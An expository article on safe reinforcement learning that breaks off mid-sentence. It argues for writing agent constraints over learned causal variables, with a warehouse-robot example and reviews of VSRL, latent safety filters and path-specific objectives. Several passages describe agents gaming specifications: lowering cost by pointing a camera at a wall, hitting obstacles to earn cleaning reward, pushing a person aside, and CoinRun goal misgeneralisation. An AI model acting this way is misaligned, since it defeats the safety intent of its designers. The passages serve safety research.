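# Writing agent constraints over learned causal variables instead of raw observations

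## Agents, observations, hidden state and causal models

A constraint on an AI agent is a condition that its states or actions must satisfy regardless of the reward. For example, a warehouse robot that carries goods might have to stay at least 1.5 metres from any person. Its engineers must express that rule in quantities the robot can compute, and they can do this in two broad ways. The first is to use the camera image directly. Nearly everyone in the images the engineers collected wears an orange safety vest, so they make the robot stop whenever a large enough patch of the image is orange. The second is to train a model to estimate the distance to the nearest person, and make the robot stop whenever the estimate falls below 1.5 metres.

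On the training images, the two rules halt the robot at nearly the same moments, so testing on those images gives the engineers little reason to prefer either. Then the company switches to blue vests. The orange rule now lets the robot drive up to people but still halts it for traffic cones. The distance rule may still work, because a person's distance doesn't depend on the color of their vest, but it may fail just as badly if the model relied on orange to estimate distance.

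Clothing can change how real automatic braking systems respond to pedestrians. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested three 2023 cars at 40 km/h with an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road in the dark. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, the braking systems of the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow the car. The Subaru Forester's system braked fully in all but one trial, whatever the mannequin wore. The American motoring association AAA found similar variation between cars in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). High-visibility clothing did not worsen performance by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Both tests measured braking from outside the system, so they do not show whether a colour cue, a distance estimate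 or the sensor itself caused the failures.

### States, costs and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. At each step the environment is in a *state* $s$, such as the positions and velocities of the robot, the shelves and the people. The agent chooses an *action* $a$ and receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$, for example for delivering a parcel. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

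A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and treat it as the standard one for safe reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

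In the warehouse, $c$ is 1 on every step that the robot spends within 1.5 metres of someone and 0 on every other step. $J_c$ is then the expected number of steps spent too close, with later steps counting for less. (Many benchmark tasks drop the discount and set the limit on a plain sum over an episode, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out, so a value of $d$ means little until one knows which sum it limits.)

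This constraint is weaker than it looks because it limits only an expectation. With the plain sum and $d = 0.1$, a policy passes if it keeps its distance in 99 of every 100 episodes and spends ten steps beside somebody in the other one, since its expected cost is exactly 0.1. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) stresses that the guarantee is only statistical, because it limits average cost over many episodes and forbids no individual violation. The warehouse needs the stricter kind of constraint that Kushwaha and colleagues call instantaneous, which must hold at every step. Their example for self-driving cars, $\text{distance}(s_t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}$, has the same form as the warehouse rule. Engineers often enforce such a rule with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces the ones that fail.

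A common way to train under the average-cost version is to maximise $r - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. The resulting policy avoids whatever the engineers' code computes as $c$. Formally, $c$ is a function of the state, which a program can read directly in a simulator but a robot in a real warehouse cannot.

### From hidden state to observation and back

The robot's *observation* $x$ is the raw input from its sensors. *Latent variables* $z$ are the quantities behind the observation that the robot cannot read off directly, such as where a person stands. An observation function $g$ maps the latent variables to the observation: $x = g(z)$. Magliacane's university lecture *Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the example of a scene with three robot fingers and three boxes. Six positions determine the scene, and $g$ maps them to an image with far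 more pixels, so moving one finger changes one latent variable but many pixel values.

An *encoder* $E$ is a learned function that goes the other way, from the image to an estimate of the latent variables. The problem of identifiability is whether data can determine the original six positions or only some scrambled version of them.

A *latent world model* combines this learned function with a second one, which predicts the next latent vector from the current one and an action. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new dynamics, describes how a planner can use them to compare the likely outcomes of several actions before the robot takes any of them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers also apply the term to video predictors and even to any predictive structure inside a large policy. A distance rule needs a model in the original,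 narrower sense, because the planner has to work out whether a left turn now will put the robot too close two seconds from now.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a latent world model as *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Its predictions in latent space must match the encoding of what actually happens, and two different states must never share a latent vector. The encoder takes in past observations and actions as well as the current image, because a single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is swinging. The second condition matters for constraints because if a person at one metre and a person at three metres produce the same vector, no rule over that vector can separate them.

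They tested three well-known designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three deliberately easy control problems (a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a simple reaching arm). They ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predicted latent vectors with those it computed from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high reward even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps, especially when they worked from pixels. To find out what was earning the reward, they removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that score actions directly and planned with its latent dynamics alone. The pixel-trained versions then did far worse on the pendulum and the cart. In a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks from true states, reward and 30-step prediction accuracy had no detectable correlation across tasks (−0.11). They concluded that none of the models solved its task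 by faithfully modelling the environment.

These failures are more worrying because they occurred on toy problems such as a pendulum, and a warehouse is unlikely to be easier. On-time parcel delivery does not show that a robot's latent vectors track where people are.

### Causal models and interventions

The latent variables that matter most here are those linked by cause and effect. A *structural causal model* describes these links. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a set of equations and a graph. Each equation sets one variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, and the graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect.

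Three yes-or-no variables are enough for the warehouse. Let $N=1$ when a person is within 1.5 metres, $V=1$ when that person's vest is orange (or would be, if someone were there), and $O=1$ when the image contains a large orange patch. Arrows run from $N$ and from $V$ to $O$. The equation for $O$ is

$$O = 1 \ \text{ if } (N=1 \text{ and } V=1) \text{ or } U=1,$$

where the noise term $U$ stands for traffic cones and other orange clutter. Suppose that someone is near in 10% of images, that 95% of vests are orange, that clutter appears in 2% of images, and that the three are independent of one another.

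Out of 10,000 images, 1,000 have a person near. Of those, 950 show an orange vest and one more shows orange clutter, which leaves 49 with no orange. Of the other 9,000 images, 180 show clutter and 8,820 show no orange. So among images without orange the share with a person near is

$$\Pr(N=1 \mid O=0) = \frac{49}{49 + 8820} \approx 0.006 .$$

That is *observing*. An absence of orange is very good evidence that nobody is near.

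Now drape a grey cloth over the lens. This is an *intervention*: it throws out the equation for $O$, puts $O=0$ in its place, and leaves the mechanisms behind $N$ and $V$ as they were. The notation for it is $do(O=0)$. People stand wherever they stood before, so

$$\Pr(N=1 \mid do(O=0)) = \Pr(N=1) = 0.10 .$$

The two answers differ by a factor of about eighteen for the same grey image. This matters for any system that acts, because if the engineers compute the cost $c$ from orange pixels, a robot can lower $c$ by pointing its camera at a bare wall, without making anyone in the warehouse safer.

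The cloth is a *hard* intervention because it fixes a variable's value. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable gets its value and may keep some or all of its dependence on its causes. Deng and colleagues note that a policy is itself a soft intervention, since it sets the action while letting it depend on the state. Changes in the environment can be described in the same way. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies changes in data over time by which part of the causal model changed, including cases where one equation replaces another with the same inputs.

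The vest order is an intervention on $V$ alone. Suppose it cuts the orange share from 95% to 5%. The equation for $O$ and the number of people near the robot stay the same, but only 69 of the 1,000 images with someone near now contain orange, so the orange rule misses the other 931. The probability $\Pr(N=1 \mid O=0)$ rises from 0.006 to about 0.095, so an image without orange now carries almost no information about whether a person is near.

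### Three ways an environment can change

Schölkopf, Locatello and several colleagues argue in a 2021 review that much of machine learning's success comes from finding patterns in data that researchers collected so that every example comes from the same distribution. In a *distribution shift*, a system that learned from a source distribution $P$ is used on data from a different target distribution $Q$. The term covers several quite different kinds of change.

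The world may *look* different. A new camera or dimmer lamps change $\Pr(x \mid z)$, the distribution of images that a given arrangement of people produces. States may also *occur* with different frequency, as when the Christmas rush fills the aisles and changes $\Pr(z)$. Or the world may *work* differently. A wet floor lengthens the robot's stopping distance, which changes $p(z' \mid z,a)$, so a gap that was safe on a dry floor is now too short.

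*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) makes much the same distinctions for hospital scans, where $z$ is the patient's real anatomy. A new scanner causes acquisition shift, a different age mix causes population shift, and a change in how a disease affects the anatomy causes manifestation shift. For agents, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the observation mechanism, the initial states and the transition dynamics. It also covers changes to the reward and to the hardware or software that executes the policy.

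How to classify the blue vests depends on whether vest colour is among the latent variables. Wibowo and colleagues count fixed colours as part of the state, so under their scheme the vests are a change in which states occur. That is correct in the three-variable graph, where only the frequency of $V$ changed. If $V$ is removed from the graph, the same event becomes a change in how the world looks, with $\Pr(O=1 \mid N=1)$ falling from 0.951 to 0.069. The second description is more natural for a rule about distance, because the rule doesn't depend on colour.

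The distinction matters in practice because a system can withstand one kind of change and fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues regrouped published benchmark results by kind of shift. On robot-hand tasks, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under severe colour changes and 81% under severe changes of camera position. Another method, VRL3, lost its entire success rate under even mild colour changes and about a third of it under a mild camera change. (The percentages are approximate because the baselines were read from published learning curves.) In a separate benchmark, random noise on a simulated running robot's observations reduced its return by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size on its actions reduced it by 34%. These results measure task performance rather than safety, but a claim that a constraint "survives distribution shift" also means little unless it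 specifies the kind of shift.

An operator also cannot rely on the observations to detect a shift. In an example from the same paper, an agent begins 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, only 30% of runs begin on the left, and someone has mirrored the camera. The image shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so statistics over $x$ do not change, even though every reading is now wrong. If engineers had written a rule over the image to keep the agent out of the right-hand side, it would now keep the agent out of the left. An encoder trained before the mirroring would also mistake one side for the other.

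That last point applies to the warehouse too. The distance rule is a condition on $E(x)$, which the engineers fitted under $P$ to compute distance from the pixels of images full of orange vests. Once the vests are blue, the number it computes may no longer measure distance. To keep its meaning, the rule must forbid the same situations after the change as before it. Does a rule written over $E(x)$ keep its meaning under $Q$ better than one written over $x$?

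## What it means to write a constraint over a learned variable

A constraint over a learned variable has two parts. An encoder $E$ turns the observation $x$ into an estimate of something, and a rule $k$ decides whether the proposed action $a$ is acceptable given that estimate:

$$C(x,a) = k\big(E(x),\,a\big)\in\{0,1\},$$

where 1 means that the robot may go ahead. In the warehouse, $E(x)$ is the estimated distance to the nearest person, and $k$ returns 1 for any action that keeps this distance at 1.5 metres or more.

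Either $E$ or $k$ can be wrong while the other is correct. If $E$ gives two different distances the same value, no choice of $k$ can correct the error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) makes this point about all filters that sit behind an encoder. $E$ can also be correct while $k$ constrains the wrong quantity, for example because the encoder's output is in feet and the engineers wrote 1.5 with another unit in mind.

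The formula alone does little to distinguish one design from another, though, because any neural network can be split into earlier and later layers. Even a network that maps images straight to "stop" or "go" has the form $k(E(x))$. Designs differ in where $E$ and $k$ came from.

### Four kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Source of $E$ | Source of $k$ | Warehouse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on raw input | No encoder: $E(x)=x$ | Engineers write it over pixels | Stop if a large patch is orange |
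| End-to-end classifier | Training on images that people marked "safe" or "unsafe" | The same training | Stop if the "unsafe" score is high |
| Rule on labelled variables | Training on images with measured distances | Engineers write it | Stop if the estimate is below 1.5 m |
| Rule on unlabelled variables | Training to predict or reconstruct observations | A later step has to supply it | Stop if the latent vector enters a forbidden region |

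Suppose the company raises the minimum distance to 2 metres. The engineers change one number if they use labelled variables, but they have to relabel the images and retrain if they use an end-to-end classifier. They can also check a distance estimate with a tape measure, whereas an "unsafe" score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to anything they can measure.

If the variables are unlabelled, the encoder needs no annotation, but engineers still need a way to obtain $k$. They may train it on safe and unsafe examples, or give the system an image of the situation to avoid.

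Real systems can fall between the table's categories. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, train a latent vector to predict the next image, the reward and whether the agent will violate the constraint. A second network estimates the total future cost from that vector. The labels mark which moments were unsafe, but not which quantity made them so. Mootz and colleagues sort existing filters by where safety labels enter: in a classifier on a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, or in a separate encoder that learns from the safety labels alone. The classifier on a finished world model is a rule on unlabelled variables, the separate encoder is close to an end-to-end classifier, and the jointly trained model lies in between.

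### Which of these are causal

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) defines a representation as any list of functions of low-level data such as pixels. All four constraints use a representation in this sense. In the paper, a causal representation also requires a statement of which real actions count as which interventions, and a causal model over the representation that correctly predicts what those actions do.

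Suppose the engineers claim that the third number in a latent vector is the distance to the nearest person. They can test this by asking a colleague to step back two metres. The third number should rise, and the number they interpret as vest colour should not change. But they must decide beforehand that stepping back counts as an intervention on distance alone. If they wait for the result and dismiss every failure by saying the colleague must have changed something else too, no result can refute the claim. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this kind of circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the passively observed data also passes every interventional test.

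A variable can be causal and still be the wrong one for the rule. The orange patch is a causal variable, since putting the grey cloth over the lens is a clean intervention on it, but covering the lens does not move anyone.

Setting an "unsafe" score to 0.9 has no definite effect, because someone can raise the score by walking towards the robot, wetting the floor or overloading the robot, and each of these has different consequences. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the classic example of total cholesterol and heart disease. A change in total cholesterol can come from the harmful or the protective kind, so the total alone doesn't determine the effect on the heart.

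Labelled distance is the most plausible causal variable of the four, because it is a physical quantity that people can change independently. The encoder's estimate counts as a causal variable only to the extent that it tracks the label.

That leaves the latent vector that a world model learns by prediction. It may be causal, but nothing in the training requires it. Let $d$ be a person's distance in metres and $h$ the hue of their vest, from 0 for blue to 1 for orange. A model could store

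$$u_1 = d + h, \qquad u_2 = d - h .$$

No information is lost, since $d = (u_1+u_2)/2$, and a flexible enough network can predict equally well from either pair. But $u_1 = 2$ both for someone at one metre in orange and for someone at two metres in blue, so a limit on $u_1$ can't distinguish them. Raising $u_1$ with $u_2$ fixed means moving the person back and dyeing the vest at the same time. The engineers could still write the correct rule using both numbers if they knew the mixture, but training the network to predict doesn't identify it.

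Compression adds the risk that the vector omits information needed to check the rule. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, a world model trained without safety labels left out an obstacle that was plainly visible in the camera image.

### A rule over detected positions

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of a rule on labelled variables. Its system, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), puts a filter between the agent and the environment. The filter is meant to stop an agent that learns from images from taking any unsafe action, even during training.

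The encoder is an object detector $\psi$, which maps an image to the coordinates of the objects that matter for safety. A program generates its training images from one picture of each object and one background, pasting the objects at random positions and angles. The program also records these positions as labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand. For each location in a reduced copy of the image, the detector outputs the probability that an object of a given type has its centre there. It keeps local peaks of at least 0.5.

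The rule is a *monitor* $\varphi(o,a)$, which takes the detected positions $o$ and an action $a$ and returns whether the action is safe. The researchers derived it from a proof. They described the agent's permitted choices (*ctrl*) and the physics (*plant*) in a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to establish

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [\{\textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant}\}^*]\,\textit{safe}.$$

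From any permitted starting state, the system stays in the safe set no matter how many times the controller chooses an action and the world then moves to its next state.

Their braking example shows what such a monitor computes. A vehicle with speed $v$ approaches a stationary obstacle. It picks an acceleration $a$, keeps it for at most $T$ seconds, and can then brake at rate $B$. During those $T$ seconds it covers $vT + aT^2/2$ and reaches speed $v+aT$. Stopping from there takes another $(v+aT)^2/2B$. The detected gap $D$, less an allowance $\varepsilon$ for detection error, must exceed the sum. With the warehouse's 1.5 metres added to their condition, it becomes

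$$2B\,(D - 1.5 - \varepsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2vT).$$

For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s might be able to brake at 2 m/s², decide every half second and misjudge the gap by up to 0.2 metres. The monitor permits full braking at gaps above 2.7 metres, holding speed above 3.7 metres, and accelerating at 1 m/s² above about 4.4 metres. At a detected gap of 4 metres, the robot can therefore hold its speed but not accelerate.

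If the agent proposes an action that fails the check, the filter picks one at random from the actions that pass. The choice is random because if the filter always turned "accelerate" into "brake", the agent would get identical results from both and have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. The agent still learns from the whole image, so objects that matter only for reward need no detector.

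The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within $\varepsilon$ of its true position, and the designers know an upper bound on the number of objects.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and every state it reaches through safe actions offers at least one further safe action.
- The model of the physics includes everything that can actually happen.
- The model of the agent's choices includes everything the agent can actually do.

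Hunt and colleagues call these conditions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy", which is generous. The braking example assumes a stationary obstacle, so its physics is wrong if a person walks towards the robot. The condition on detection error is even harder to satisfy, because the designers have to know a bound that holds for every image the robot will ever receive.

Under the four assumptions, $\textit{safe}(\psi(s_i))$ provably holds for every image $s_i$ along the agent's path. The proof is by induction. The starting state satisfies a certain condition, each permitted step preserves that condition, and the condition implies safety. The theorem is about detected positions, and only the bound $\varepsilon$ connects them to real ones. If a detector never registers people in blue vests, $\textit{safe}(\psi(s))$ can hold at every step while the robot drives into one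 of them. A second theorem shows that if the learning algorithm would converge to the best policy without the filter, then with the filter it converges to the best safe policy.

The VSRL paper compares VSRL with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the filter, in four simple simulated environments. During training, PPO took 7,500 unsafe actions in a game of collecting and avoiding symbols, 13,983 in a cruise-control task, 3,733 in a navigation task and 3,819 in a cleaning task (medians over at least four runs). With the filter, there were none in any of the four. Final reward with the filter was higher in cruise control (967 against 529) and about the same in the other tasks. The cleaning task is the most interesting because hitting an obstacle makes new messes appear, and the agent earns reward for cleaning them up, so an agent trained only to maximize reward would have a reason to hit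 obstacles.

These results show that the design works when its assumptions hold. They are weak evidence that it would work in a new environment, because the objects had the same appearance and size as those in the detector's training data.

Later designs replace the fixed error bound with a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out examples to make the perception system return a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The filter permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. The probability holds for new data from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so a change of vests can invalidate it too. There may also be no action that passes the filter, a situation that VSRL assumes never occurs.

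Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, account for the environment's effect on perception. Their cruise control relies on detectors that estimate the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane, and fog or rain makes those estimates worse. They train a second network to infer which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system became unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe, and the corrected journeys took 2.8% longer on average. They think the other 12 may have failed because the inferred set didn't contain the true state. Experts have to list the relevant environmental conditions in advance, so the method can only correct for the ones they include.

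### A rule learned on a latent vector

Some constraints can't practically be written over positions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras don't show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and nobody has a good equation for how they slide. The paper's *latent safety filter* is a rule on unlabelled variables, and $k$ is learned too.

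They first trained a world model on recorded images and actions. For the bag, they used 1,000 sequences of random motion, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one. The resulting latent vector has 98,304 numbers, too many for anyone to write a rule over it by hand.

Next, people mark which images show a failure, and a small network $\ell(z)$ learns to output a positive number for safe latent vectors and a negative one for failures. This *failure classifier* recognises a spill once it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. The filter also needs to know when a spill has become unavoidable. For that the researchers compute a safety value, here without the discounting that they add for training:

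$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent vector that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the worst score the robot will meet if it does its best from now on. Suppose $\ell$ is $+1$ for a full bag and $-1$ for a spill. If the robot has just yanked the bag and every available action ends in a spill, the value is $\min(1,-1) = -1$, although the bag is still full. If lowering the bag would save it, the value is $+1$.

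In a simulated task with blocks, the value function turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

The action that maximises the next value defines a *fallback policy*. The researchers train both the value function and this policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill more real sweets during this training. In use, the filter predicts the next latent vector under the proposed action. If that vector's value is above a small threshold (0.3 for the real arm), the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The same filter can work with any controller, including a human.

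In a simple driving task with one obstacle, where the exact answer was available for comparison, the image-based filter classified states almost as well as a filter with access to the true state ($F_1$ scores of 0.984 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect). Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where escape was possible, compared with 246 for the version with the true state. In the block task, a block fell in 18 of 50 runs without the filter and 10 of 50 with it, which is encouraging but not decisive. On the real arm, a controller that had learned from careless demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

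*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), by other researchers, has since applied the design to a walking Unitree G1 humanoid, with one-metre safety boundaries around obstacles.

Learning the constraint from labels covers more kinds of failure than VSRL does, since a person can label a spill without being able to define one. However, nobody can read the resulting rule. No number in the system represents "sweets on the table", so an engineer who wants to permit one spilled Skittle but not five has nothing to edit. Prediction errors in the world model can also cause errors in the safety value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when recent predictions have been poor. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their practical system has no formal assurance. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot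 does its best to avoid failure as its own model represents it.

### Rules about states and rules about effects

"No person within 1.5 metres" is a rule about a state. To check it, the robot only needs to know where people are, not how they got there. "Do not cause a person to move" is a rule about an effect, which the robot can't check from position data alone, however much it has.

A robot might speed down an aisle towards a packer, who jumps clear when it is still three metres away. The robot never breaks the distance rule, and it may even learn that speeding clears the aisle. If the packer had instead walked off at the same moment because her shift had ended, the sequence of positions would be identical, but the robot would not have caused her to move.

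To tell the two apart, one has to compare what happens under the robot's action with what would have happened under some default, such as waiting:

$$\Pr(\text{person moves} \mid do(\text{speed})) - \Pr(\text{person moves} \mid do(\text{wait})).$$

Recorded frequencies don't give this difference directly. If robots mostly speed at the end of a shift, when people leave anyway, the records will exaggerate the effect of speeding. The causal graph shows that the time of day influences both speeding and people leaving, so the estimate has to correct for it. The graph also shows what the robot can affect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision to that outcome.

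*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the graph to remove an agent's incentive to produce certain effects. The method starts from what the paper calls *delicate* state, meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way to earn 10.

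A *path-specific objective* scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state stayed as it would have been under a default action. Write $W$ for the person's position, $\bar a$ for the default action and $\pi$ for the policy the agent will follow later. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,W_{\bar a}}\big],$$

the expected total reward when the agent takes action $a$ but $W$ takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$. In the graph, this amounts to cutting every path from the agent's action to the person's position. By this calculation the person is still on the path after a push, so pushing and then taking the short way earns 0. The long way earns 1, and the agent takes it. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does use the short way, because it had nothing to gain by bringing that about.

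Farquhar and colleagues note that a penalty for pushing would also work here. Their method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty.

The constraint removes the agent's reason to move people, but the agent may still move them as a side effect of something else, so it is weaker than the rule "do not cause a person to move". This happened in a simulated recommendation system where the delicate state was users' preferences. The researchers' objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, but didn't stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat. The method therefore makes an agent safe only where unmotivated influence is harmless, a property the researchers call stability and describe as hard to prove.

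A constraint on path-specific effects also requires more knowledge than a distance rule does. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine these effects, because the calculation combines the consequences of one action with the position a person would have under another, and no real run contains both. A simulator or further assumptions can supply the missing information. Someone also has to provide the causal graph, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the open difficulties because it is often "unclear how to carve up reality".

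A path-specific objective also places a stricter requirement on the encoder than the distance rule does. The distance rule can use a latent vector that mixes distance with vest colour, provided that $k$ undoes the mixture. A path-specific objective has to hold the person's position at its default value while everything else responds to the action. If the engineers hold $u_1 = d + h$ fixed instead, the person can still move as long as the vest changes colour to match.

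## The argument that such constraints survive a change of environment

The case for writing rules over causal variables has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a situation is harmful depends on the state of the world, and not on how that state appears to a sensor.
2. When an environment changes, usually only a few of its mechanisms change, and often only the one that produces observations.
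3. After the change, the encoder still estimates the variables in the rule accurately.
4. So the rule forbids the same situations as before.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows almost trivially. The hard part is getting them to hold together.

The premise about harm is the safest. A robot that hits a packer does the same damage whether her vest is orange or blue. An exception is a rule against showing a customer's password on a screen, where the pixels themselves do the harm. A more common problem is that harm also depends on parts of the state that the rule leaves out, such as the robot's speed or the grip of the floor.

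### Sparse changes and the coin at the end of the level

The best-known form of the premise about mechanisms is the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, from the 2021 review by Schölkopf, Locatello and their colleagues. It holds that small changes in the data tend to come from changes in only a few of a system's causal mechanisms, although the same event may seem to change everything if the system is described in any other terms.

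The warehouse graph from earlier makes this concrete. The probability of any combination of a nearby person ($N$), an orange vest ($V$) and an orange patch ($O$) is

$$\Pr(N)\,\Pr(V)\,\Pr(O \mid N,V),$$

with one factor for each mechanism. The vest order changes $\Pr(V)$ and leaves the other two alone. Now suppose an engineer starts from the pixels and writes the same probability as $\Pr(O)\Pr(N \mid O)\Pr(V \mid N,O)$. All three factors change. The share of images with an orange patch falls from 11.3% to 2.5%. Among those images, the share with someone near falls from 84% to 28%. Where there is both a person and an orange patch, the chance that the vest is orange falls from 99.9% to 72%. A model built the second way has to relearn everything because of one purchase order.

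Some AI safety researchers have proposed using this idea against *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to collect a coin at the end of the level. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also use CoinRun as a test in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*.

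In training, going to the end of the level earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin. The proposed remedy is to learn a representation with separate variables for the coin's position and the end of the level, so that the goal can refer to the coin alone. The same remedy would use separate variables for people and the color orange.

One limit of this argument is that if the coin is at the end of every training level, the agent can't tell from reward data which of the two variables earned the reward, however well its representation separates them. An engineer who writes the rule by hand can choose the coin, but must first know which variable represents it. Otherwise the agent needs some levels where the coin is not at the end. Separate variables should reduce how many such levels it needs, because it only has to learn which variable matters.

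### How encoder errors become rule errors

We can state the premise about the encoder quantitatively for a threshold rule. Let $d$ be the true distance to the nearest person, $\hat d = E(x)$ the estimate, and $\tau = 1.5$ metres the threshold. The engineers want the robot to stop when $d<\tau$, but the rule they can run stops it when $\hat d<\tau$.

Let $e \ge 0$ be a tolerance, and suppose the estimate is off by at most $e$ and the true distance is more than $e$ from the threshold.

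- If $d > \tau + e$, then $\hat d \ge d - e > \tau$, so neither rule stops the robot.
- If $d < \tau - e$, then $\hat d \le d + e < \tau$, so both rules stop it.

The rules can therefore disagree only if the estimate is off by more than $e$ or the true distance lies within $e$ of the threshold. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their chances:

$$\Pr_Q(\text{rules disagree}) \;\le\; \Pr_Q\big(|\hat d - d| > e\big) + \Pr_Q\big(|d-\tau| \le e\big).$$

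This holds for every $e$, so the engineers can use whichever value gives the smallest sum. Here are some invented but plausible figures for the warehouse, as shares of all moments:

| Tolerance $e$ | True distance within $e$ of 1.5 m | Error above $e$, orange vests | Bound, orange vests | Error above $e$, blue vests | Bound, blue vests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1% | 6% | 7% | 45% | 46% |
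| 0.2 m | 2% | 1% | **3%** | 30% | 32% |
| 0.5 m | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 12% | **17%** |

The two rules disagree at most 3% of the time when the vests are orange, but the best available bound rises to 17% when the vests are blue, even though people's positions and the rule are the same.

By the earlier counts, the orange-patch rule disagrees with the true rule in 2.3% of images before the vest order (49 missed people and 180 needless stops per 10,000) and in 11.1% afterwards. The later rate is worse than never stopping, which would be wrong in 10% of images. A bound of 17% doesn't guarantee that the distance rule does any better. Whether it does depends entirely on how well the encoder handles blue.

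Missed people matter more than needless stops, and the engineers can trade one for the other. If the robot stops whenever the estimate is below $\tau + e$, it can miss someone only if the encoder overestimates the distance by more than $e$:

$$\Pr_Q(\text{miss}) \le \Pr_Q(\hat d - d > e).$$

With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot misses someone in at most 1% of moments while the vests are orange. But someone is near in only 10% of moments, so if the errors all fall then, the robot could miss a nearby person in one of every ten such moments. With blue vests the bound is 30%, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 10% of moments when someone is near. A useful test would measure the encoder's errors specifically when someone is close.

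When the rule is written over distance, therefore, the encoder has to be robust instead of the rule. This helps because the engineers can retrain the encoder without reconsidering what counts as too close, and they can use one repaired encoder for several rules.

There is also a tension between the premises. An encoder infers the state from the image, and by Bayes' rule that inference depends on two things:

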